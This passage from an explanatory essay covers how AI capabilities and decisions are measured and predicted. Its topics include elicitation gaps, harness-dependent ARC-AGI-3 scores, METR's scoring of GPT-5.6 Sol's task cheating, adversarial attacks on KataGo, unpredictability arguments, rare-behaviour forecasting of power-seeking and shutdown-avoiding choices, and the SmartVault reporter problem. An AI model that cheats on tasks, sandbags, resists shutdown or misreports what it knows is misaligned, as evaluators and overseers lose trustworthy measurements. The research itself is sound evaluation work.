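So the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the reader. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers than the others.

People's confidence was also less well calibrated than the models', mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. The study's design probably made this worse, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. Only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, and participants may have expected the better results they get in everyday use. That expectation would not explain why they could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

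In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words long and its short ones 34, while a third kind stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Across the three models, people who read the long explanations ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who read only the answer and the model's confidence.

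Wording helped more. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure", so the researchers tested what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own confidence. When they kept only the responses where the two agreed, both gaps shrank. However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if one has no other way to find the right one.

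### What a failed test shows

Evaluators replace such impressions with counts of successes and failures. If a model solves a test problem without guessing or having seen the answer before, it can solve that problem under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used a poor prompt, allowed too little time or left out a tool the model needed. Bringing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test brings out and what better methods would bring out.

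Suppose a model fails at a task 20 times out of 20. If its chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of 20 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, an evaluator can look for the $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

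If a model fails a task in all 20 attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is no higher than about 14%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will still fail all 20 attempts in 12% of such tests. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 attempts without a success.

The 14% also applies only to that task and that version of the model, with the same prompt, time limit and tools. The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, $p$. If someone gives the model a code interpreter, $p$ may be very different, and the 20 failures put no limit on the new value. More attempts with the old setup would only measure the old value more precisely. A system might also underperform deliberately, and then its failures would reveal even less about what it can do.

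### One model, two scores

Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much the setup can matter. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games.

A language model plays a game through a harness, which is software that sends it the state of the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for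 the model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

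Anyone who had seen only the Standard results might have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond Astra. The score was still accurate for its purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of this kind, between Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

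Astra's high score is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions the median successful player needed for each level. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

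It does not claim that Astra is AGI. Every game has fixed goals and rules that work the same way each time, unlike most situations outside a game. Success with one setup also doesn't guarantee success with another, as Astra's Standard scores show.

### What to do with cheating

Evaluators must also decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that this decision could change a result by a factor of more than twenty. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

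GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

None of these treatments is clearly right. If a student copies the answer to an exam question, the examiner doesn't find out whether the student could have solved it. Counting the attempt as a failure underestimates a student who could have solved it, and counting it as a success overestimates one who couldn't. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

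METR's usual method is to count cheating as failure, which gives the low figure of 11.3 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The low figure reasonably describes what the model achieved within the rules, but it is not an upper limit on what the model could do.

### Old models and missing settings

ARC Prize and METR published enough detail for readers to see these problems, but most research papers that test language models do not. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 and estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, though each paper tested only particular models. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% stated whether it was on or off. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not realise that the finding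 is about a small, older model with no access to web search.

They also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so the researchers had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Both figures show a lag, but its size depends heavily on the estimated dates.

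Small handicaps in a test can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor give a simplified example in which nine parts of the setup, such as the prompt and the tools, each let a model show 90% of its ability. If the effects are independent, the model shows only $0.9^9$, or 39%, of its ability. Real effects are not independent, since a good tool can make up for a poor prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models or better setups, so they can't say how many of the published findings would change.

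### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak play

Elicitation gaps make systems look less capable than they are. An excellent record can make a system look more capable than it is, as happened with KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go largely through self-play and became stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes another program trained solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat it.

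In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacking program let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't treat the ring as in danger until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

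KataGo's strength misled observers about what it understood. Even a modestly skilled Go player knows that surrounded stones are in danger whatever shape they form, so observers naturally assumed that a program far stronger than any professional knew this too. But self-play corrects mistakes only in positions that come up, and two copies of KataGo probably had little reason to build rings of stones. KataGo's record accurately reflected how well it played against ordinary opponents, but not how it would fare against one that looked for a weakness.

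Later attempts to fix the problem had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training the program on ring positions constructed by people, training it against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but every defence failed against new attackers trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. An evaluator who had only repeated the old attack would have concluded that some of the defended programs were safe.

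This was a severe test, because the attackers could practise against a program that didn't change in response. Many released AI systems give outsiders a similar opportunity.

### Measuring questions as well as systems

Even a fair average score doesn't show which tasks a system will fail. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare such a score to learning that a high jumper has cleared 85% of her attempts, which is of little use without knowing how high the bar was. If we know she can reliably clear two metres, we can predict that she will clear 1.8 metres and fail at three.

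Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measured how demanding 16,108 questions from 63 tasks are. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people believe. Each question gets a level on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For example, in one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

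GPT-4o assigned the levels because paying people to rate every question on every scale would have cost too much. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people.

The researchers then tested 15 language models and calculated a profile for each. For a scale such as natural science, they grouped the questions by level, leaving out any question with a higher level on some other scale, so that natural science was among its greatest demands. They worked out the share of right answers at each level $d$ and fitted a falling curve to the results, roughly

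$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s\,(d - a)}}$$

where $s$ is how steeply success falls. The number $a$ is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. One large Llama model had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It did not get everything right below that level, but the easier the questions were, the more often it succeeded.

Unlike an average score, the ability score doesn't depend much on the mix of questions. The Llama model answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the researchers had repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its average would have dropped below 40%, but its ability score would have stayed at 4.3. The scales also showed that some benchmarks test something other than what their names suggest. A civil service exam that is supposed to measure logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales.

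### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on a model's earlier results to predict whether that model would answer a particular question correctly. The program's input was the question's 18 levels and a number for how hard the answer was to guess. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, which is the same kind of test as in the table on human confidence.

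The figure was 84% for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for entirely new tasks, and 75% for new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score would give 50%, because it assigns the same chance to every question. A language model that the researchers trained to predict directly from the text did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 79% on new tasks.

These predictions look much better than the 59% or 60% that people achieved in the confidence experiment, although the questions and models were different. The program also had thousands of earlier results to learn from, while the participants saw one answer at a time.

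GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, even when the researchers used methods that ignored its ratings. So although those ratings may partly reflect what GPT-4o itself finds hard, that is probably not the main reason it was the most predictable.

The drop on new benchmarks is more serious, because users most need predictions for unfamiliar work. The drop was largest, at 5 to 11 points, for models trained to reason at length. Zhou and colleagues think a wider range of questions, including more very hard ones, would bring the figure back up, but they have not yet shown this. The scales also do little to predict how a system will fare against an opponent like the one that beat KataGo, because they measure performance on typical questions at each level of difficulty. KataGo would have earned an excellent profile from typical games of Go.

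### From profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues used the same approach to ask which workplace tasks suit which AI systems. They profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions and reduced the results to eight broad capabilities. They also surveyed 410 employees in jobs from warehouse work to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five mental abilities it would need most.

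A system's suitability for an activity is then a weighted geometric mean:

$$S = \prod_k \theta_k^{\,w_k}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the system's level on capability $k$, and $w_k$ is that capability's share of the points. As in Fourati's AGI scores, a serious weakness lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average.

All six models did best on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst on keeping track of objects and reasoning about how to use them. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the others hardly changed. Employees had given most of their points to planning, memory and language for almost everything they did. The method in its present form is therefore better for identifying the strongest model overall than for matching different models to different jobs.

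The scores rank systems but do not give the probability that one will succeed. Employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the work demands. Language is essential both for greeting a hotel guest and for negotiating a contract, but negotiating requires far more skill. The researchers recovered the profiles of 20 simulated systems quite accurately, but the simulation used the same assumptions as their method. They have yet to check the scores against how well real systems do these jobs.

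Prunty and colleagues argue that companies should care more about whether a system's failures are predictable than about getting the highest average score. A weaker system that always fails at the same identifiable kind of task can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unexpectedly, because staff know when to take over. However, their profiles describe models on their own, and companies often add memory and tools. A program that records where objects are could largely make up for a model's low score on tracking them.

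## Predicting what a system will decide

An observer may know that a system can do a task without knowing how it will do it. A program told to find the cheapest way to Rome might book a bus, a flight with two changes, or a return ticket with the return half left unused. The better the program is at finding cheap tickets, the less likely the observer is to predict its answer.

### Deep Blue's moves and Deep Blue's wins

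The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can give a character a high IQ, but still has to come up with the character's ideas.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, argues that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Its example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have known its moves in advance.

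They did know that it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do next but confident of the outcome it will reach.

A spectator can expect Deep Blue to win a chess game without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the outcome. Suppose she has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose, so she gives each a probability of 5%, and a second program picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose badly. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, she should suspect that she has missed something, whereas the same move from the random program is probably a blunder.

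Her confidence in Deep Blue comes from knowing how it chooses its moves, which her list of probabilities leaves out. With unlimited time to calculate, she could work out the moves and would not need the probabilities. Her confidence also depends on being right about its goal. Someone who expected Stockfish to win, without knowing that its owner had lowered its Skill Level, would be wrong about both the outcome and the moves.

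### From the chessboard to the open world

A system is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains why this depends on the domain as well as the system. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each empty or marked with an X or an O, so there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ boards. People can learn to play it perfectly, and even a vastly more intelligent player can do no better than draw against someone who has.

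Chess has too many positions to list, but an observer can list every legal move in a given position, and the engine will choose one of them. No such list exists for an agent with a web browser and a bank card, which might complete a task by hiring a stranger, writing a program or taking advantage of a mistake on a website.

Because a game takes place in the real world, a player may have options beyond the legal moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe player that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. An ordinary tic-tac-toe program could not do this, because it only evaluates which square to mark. An observer must therefore judge what a system can't do by the actions it can evaluate and carry out, rather than by what its task is called.

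In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would lack the physics to see why it works. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stay in control of an AI system by approving its plans in advance.

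A system can surprise its observers without being more intelligent than they are, because it may search where people don't look. For example, the program that beat KataGo lost easily to amateurs, but it found a strategy that observers had little reason to expect, given KataGo's long record of victories.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. It is a proof by contradiction with four steps:

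1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof's first step must assume that people can predict every decision. A chess player who could foresee 95 of Deep Blue's next 100 moves might still lose because of the other five, so she would not be its equal. The proof therefore does not rule out predicting most of a superintelligence's decisions, or all of its easy ones. For example, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, though he expects them to be limited, especially in unfamiliar domains.

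The third step works only if the person makes the predictions without help. Anyone can run a second copy of Stockfish with the same settings and, if both copies search to a fixed depth on a single processor thread, use it to predict the first copy's moves. She could then match Stockfish move for move without becoming any better at chess. Arbital's version of the principle includes the condition "without machine aid", which Yampolskiy's proof needs but does not state. A reader of the Arbital entry similarly points out that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, given an absurd amount of time.

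When developers test a model before release, they are running a copy of it. Running a copy predicts an agent's decisions less well than a chess engine's. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a copy may choose differently unless it uses the same random numbers. An agent's later decisions also depend on the web pages and emails it receives, and a copy in a test environment will receive different ones.

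The proof also does not cover outcomes. Yampolskiy writes that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, but he concludes that unpredictability will always make it impossible for AI to be completely safe. This does not follow, because safety requires ruling out harmful actions, which can be possible without predicting which harmless action a system will choose. For example, everybody can foresee that Stockfish won't transfer money, even though nobody can foresee its moves unaided.

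In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) grants this for the simplest case, a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which he calls fully controllable and safe because developers can verify it from its source code. He is worried about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Ruling out harmful actions may well be impossible for such a system, but showing this would need a separate argument, because the four steps above are only about predicting exact decisions.

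### Replies to Vinge

Vinge had made a broader claim in 1993, that creating superhuman intelligence would put an "opaque wall across the future", beyond which everything was unknowable. The economist Robin Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998, and 13 did.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, doubted that the future would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought people should be able to use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought people could make more detailed predictions by asking what the creators of the first superintelligence would value. That superintelligence would be powerful enough to reshape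 the world to fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly what the world would look like.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, accepted that predictions might become much less reliable but thought that people could still rule out some possibilities, for example by using the laws of physics. In an earlier email, *Re: The Singularity*, Nielsen (1998) had suggested that a quantum computer might be incomprehensible in the sense that no ordinary computer could simulate it. When Hanson asked whether that was the relevant sense, Nielsen agreed that it wasn't. People who can't simulate a machine may still be able to predict something about what it will do.

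Vinge then restated his view in *Singularity* (1998), writing that superhuman intelligence would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in another email headed *Singularity*, found it hard to object to this weaker claim.

Nielsen's approach is the safer of the two, but physics allows nearly everything an observer is likely to worry about, including fraud. It excludes possibilities such as faster-than-light travel. Bostrom's predictions are more informative but require many more assumptions. His prediction of expansion into space assumes that more matter and energy make nearly any goal easier to achieve, and his detailed forecasts assume that observers can find out what the system values.

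### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem, which Turing had already shown to be unsolvable. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program squares numbers. To find out whether some program $A$ ever stops on input $i$, they could write a new program $T$:

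1. Read a number $n$.
2. Run $A$ on $i$ and ignore the result.
3. Return $n \times n$.

If $A$ stops, $T$ squares numbers. If $A$ runs forever, $T$ never reaches the third line and returns nothing. The checker's result for $T$ would therefore show whether $A$ stops. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for any other property of this kind, including "never outputs a command to delete files".

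The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a program whose only line is "return $n \times n$" plainly squares numbers. Engineers therefore write important software in restricted forms that are easier to check. They also use checkers that sometimes reject a good program but never approve a bad one, which the theorem allows.

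The main obstacle to checking a language model is the number of possible prompts, not Rice's theorem. A network of fixed size takes a fixed number of steps to produce each token, so it always stops. If prompt length is limited, an observer could in principle try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens each. An observer can sometimes reduce the number of cases by asking a less detailed question. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some of these, the large-scale pattern is predictable even though nobody can work out the state of every cell without running the whole process.

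### Many goals behind the same behaviour

Bostrom proposed predicting a system's decisions from its values. Observers usually have to infer those values from the system's behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to identify them. They were writing about how machines could learn what people want, but the proof applies to anything that acts.

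They describe an agent with two parts. The reward function $R$ gives a value to each action in each situation, and so represents what the agent wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the full list of what it does in every situation, an explanation of the agent is any pair that satisfies

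$$p(R) = \pi$$

For every reward function and every policy, some planner makes this equation true. Deep Blue's games, for example, fit all of these explanations:

| What it wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | It picks the best move for its goal |
| To lose | It picks the worst move for its goal |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It picks the best move for its goal |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule that produces these moves |

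Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last three explanations, which most people would dismiss as needlessly complicated, are never much more complex than the sensible one, at least by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program), which Legg and Hutter also used. Given any explanation of Deep Blue, a short extra program can work out the moves it implies and assign a reward of 1 to each, which gives the third explanation. Replacing "win" with "lose" and "best" with "worst" takes an even shorter program.

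Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of a human being is considerably longer than the strange ones. It has to separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make, and people disagree about which is which. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses this as

$$H(R, p) > H(\pi)$$

where $H$ measures how much information something contains. An observer who has the complete policy still lacks some of the information in the pair. This part of the argument is less certain than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, and the lengths also depend on the programming language.

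The theorem still allows prediction, because its observer already knows what the agent does in every situation. All four explanations of Deep Blue therefore predict the same moves. They would predict different moves if someone changed the agent. For example, if Deep Blue's goal were to lose and a fault made it pick the worst move for that goal, repairing the fault would make it start losing. The explanations also matter to anyone trying to help an agent achieve its goals. Without assumptions about how rational the agent is, the helper cannot rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

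People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the code. The developers of a language model know which reward they used in training, but the trained network may pursue something that only tended to coincide with that reward.

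### The same record, two different decisions

A real observer sees only some situations and wants to predict what a system will do in others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this is possible under assumptions that favour the observer. The observer knows the system's goal and has unlimited data on what happens after each decision in one environment. The system always picks the decision that is best according to its own world model. It is also "grounded", meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision in that environment.

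In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to maximise the share of patients who recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. In the original environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range, and the results are as follows:

| | Patients in the range (40%) | Other patients (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | Half recover | A third recover |
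| Treatment B | All recover | A third recover |

Then a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in that range. The system might choose treatment A, even though B seems the obvious choice because it did better in that range and no worse outside it.

The table describes patients who were in the range naturally, so it does not show how the other 60% would respond if a drug put them there. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both fit the table perfectly. In the first, B would cure 80% of the new patients and A would cure 20%; in the second, B would cure 40% and A would cure 80%. An observer cannot tell from the record which model the system has.

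Under B, the 40% of patients who were naturally in the range will all recover. Anywhere from none to all of the others might recover too, so the system might believe that B's success rate is anywhere between 40% and 100%. By the same reasoning, it might believe that A's is anywhere between 20% and 80%. It could therefore believe that B is up to 80 percentage points better than A or up to 40 points worse.

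To rule out a decision $d^*$, the observer needs another decision $d$ that is better even in its worst case than $d^*$ is in its best. When the outcome is either success or failure and the system has no other information about the patient, this means

$$P_d(\text{success}, z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(\text{success}, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the condition the change will impose on everyone, such as blood pressure in the range, and $P_d$ gives the probabilities in the original environment after decision $d$. In the example, the left side for B is 0.4 and the right side for A is $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, so the observer cannot rule out A. If no decision passes this test against another, there are always two world models that fit the data and lead to different choices.

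The test is easier to pass when the new condition was already common. Suppose 90% of the original patients had been in the range, and the share of all patients who were in the range and recovered was 80% under B and 30% under A. B would then cure at least 80% of the new patients and A at most 40%, so the observer could be certain the system would choose B.

Data from more environments also narrows the limits. Vague warnings don't help. If the system and the observer know only that something about blood pressure will change, the record gives no information about which treatment the system will prefer. Knowing the result of the change helps a little. If the new patients are older and 90% of them are in the range, the observer can tell that B will seem at most about 55 points worse than A for those patients.

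Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. If the system's probabilities may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, it might consider B anywhere from 55 points worse to 88 points better. They also consider a system that has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of recovery. If at least 90% of patients who recover count as healthy by that notion, the range runs from 64 points worse to 82 points better. If the observer knows nothing about how that notion relates to recovery, the system might prefer either treatment by any amount.

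Observers also cannot tell from the record how much harm the system thinks it is doing. Everyone in the range recovers with B, so only patients outside it could have done better with A. A third of those patients recover with A, and a third recover with B. The system could believe that the same people recover with either treatment, in which case B harms nobody, or that different people recover with each, in which case 20% of all patients would have done better with A.

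These limits cover every world model that fits the data, including some a real system would be unlikely to learn. A doctor who predicted that the system would choose B might usually be right, but she would be relying on her own ideas about medicine and how such systems learn. The observer in the warehouse could recover the robot's model from its choices only because she could give it new goals, whereas this observer can only watch.

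### Forecasting rare behaviour

An observer can make useful statistical forecasts if the situations stay the same and only their number grows. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release, and the public may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict behaviour at the larger scale even when it never appeared in the smaller test.

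They start from the chance that one particular request will lead to the behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. Evaluators can estimate such chances from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, or by asking the same question many times. These estimates are much more informative than a count of failures, because requests that all failed may have had very different chances of succeeding.

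The next step is to look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests $n$ increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests a pattern for many kinds of data, which Jones and colleagues assume here:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

The constants $C$ and $\beta$ are estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have at least a one-in-a-million ($10^{-6}$) chance of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 ($10^{-4}$) chance. The exponent shrank by a third when $n$ grew tenfold. Two more tenfold increases, each shrinking the exponent by another third, give $10^{-2.67}$ and $10^{-1.78}$. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests is a chance of about 1.7%, even though the behaviour may never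 have appeared in the test.

Even if every request has a tiny chance, the total can be large. If 100,000 people each send a request with a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of them will succeed is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-5}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. The comparison method assumed that all the probabilities, after the same transformation, followed a bell curve. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

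| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a given risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance that at least one request succeeds (from 1,000 tests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but a minority of very bad forecasts raised that average, and 72% came within a factor of ten. The actual probabilities were also tiny, and the average error was less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

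Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. The forecasts for the riskiest request were off by about 17 percentage points on average. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether its chance of success would exceed 50%.

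The method also works for a model's own choices. Jones and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option would give the model more power, keep it from being switched off, or copy its weights elsewhere. They varied the model's standing instructions in 100,000 ways, for example by making it a sales assistant or a medical adviser. For each question, they forecast the probability of the bad choice under the instructions most likely to produce it, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when none of the test instructions had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

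Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test used, because checking billions would have cost too much. They think the curve will continue but haven't shown it. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, but real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and attackers adapt on purpose. The medical example shows how much a change in conditions can matter, though developers can partly allow for it by updating the forecast with new requests after release.

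Someone also has to name a behaviour before a program can look for it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test took actions their developers had not foreseen, according to a METR investigation published that August.

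## Asking a system what it knows

A language model can answer questions, so an observer who can't tell from its behaviour what it knows can ask it. The answer helps only if it reports the information the system has. Developers can reward answers that people mark as correct, but observers most need to ask about things those people can't check.

### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond from thieves. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would approve of.

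People can follow some of these plans but not others. The footage may show a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is there, or because a thief has taken it and put a fake screen in front of the camera. The predictor must have information about the tampering to predict the footage correctly in the second case. That information is latent, meaning that the people watching can't observe it directly, and they would like to get it by asking the predictor whether the diamond is still in the room.

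Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers could train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would hope the reporter also answered honestly about plans nobody can follow.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in the room, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. In the easy cases that person is always right, so the two reporters give identical answers. When a thief uses a trick that people can't detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone,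 but the simulator reports that it is safe.

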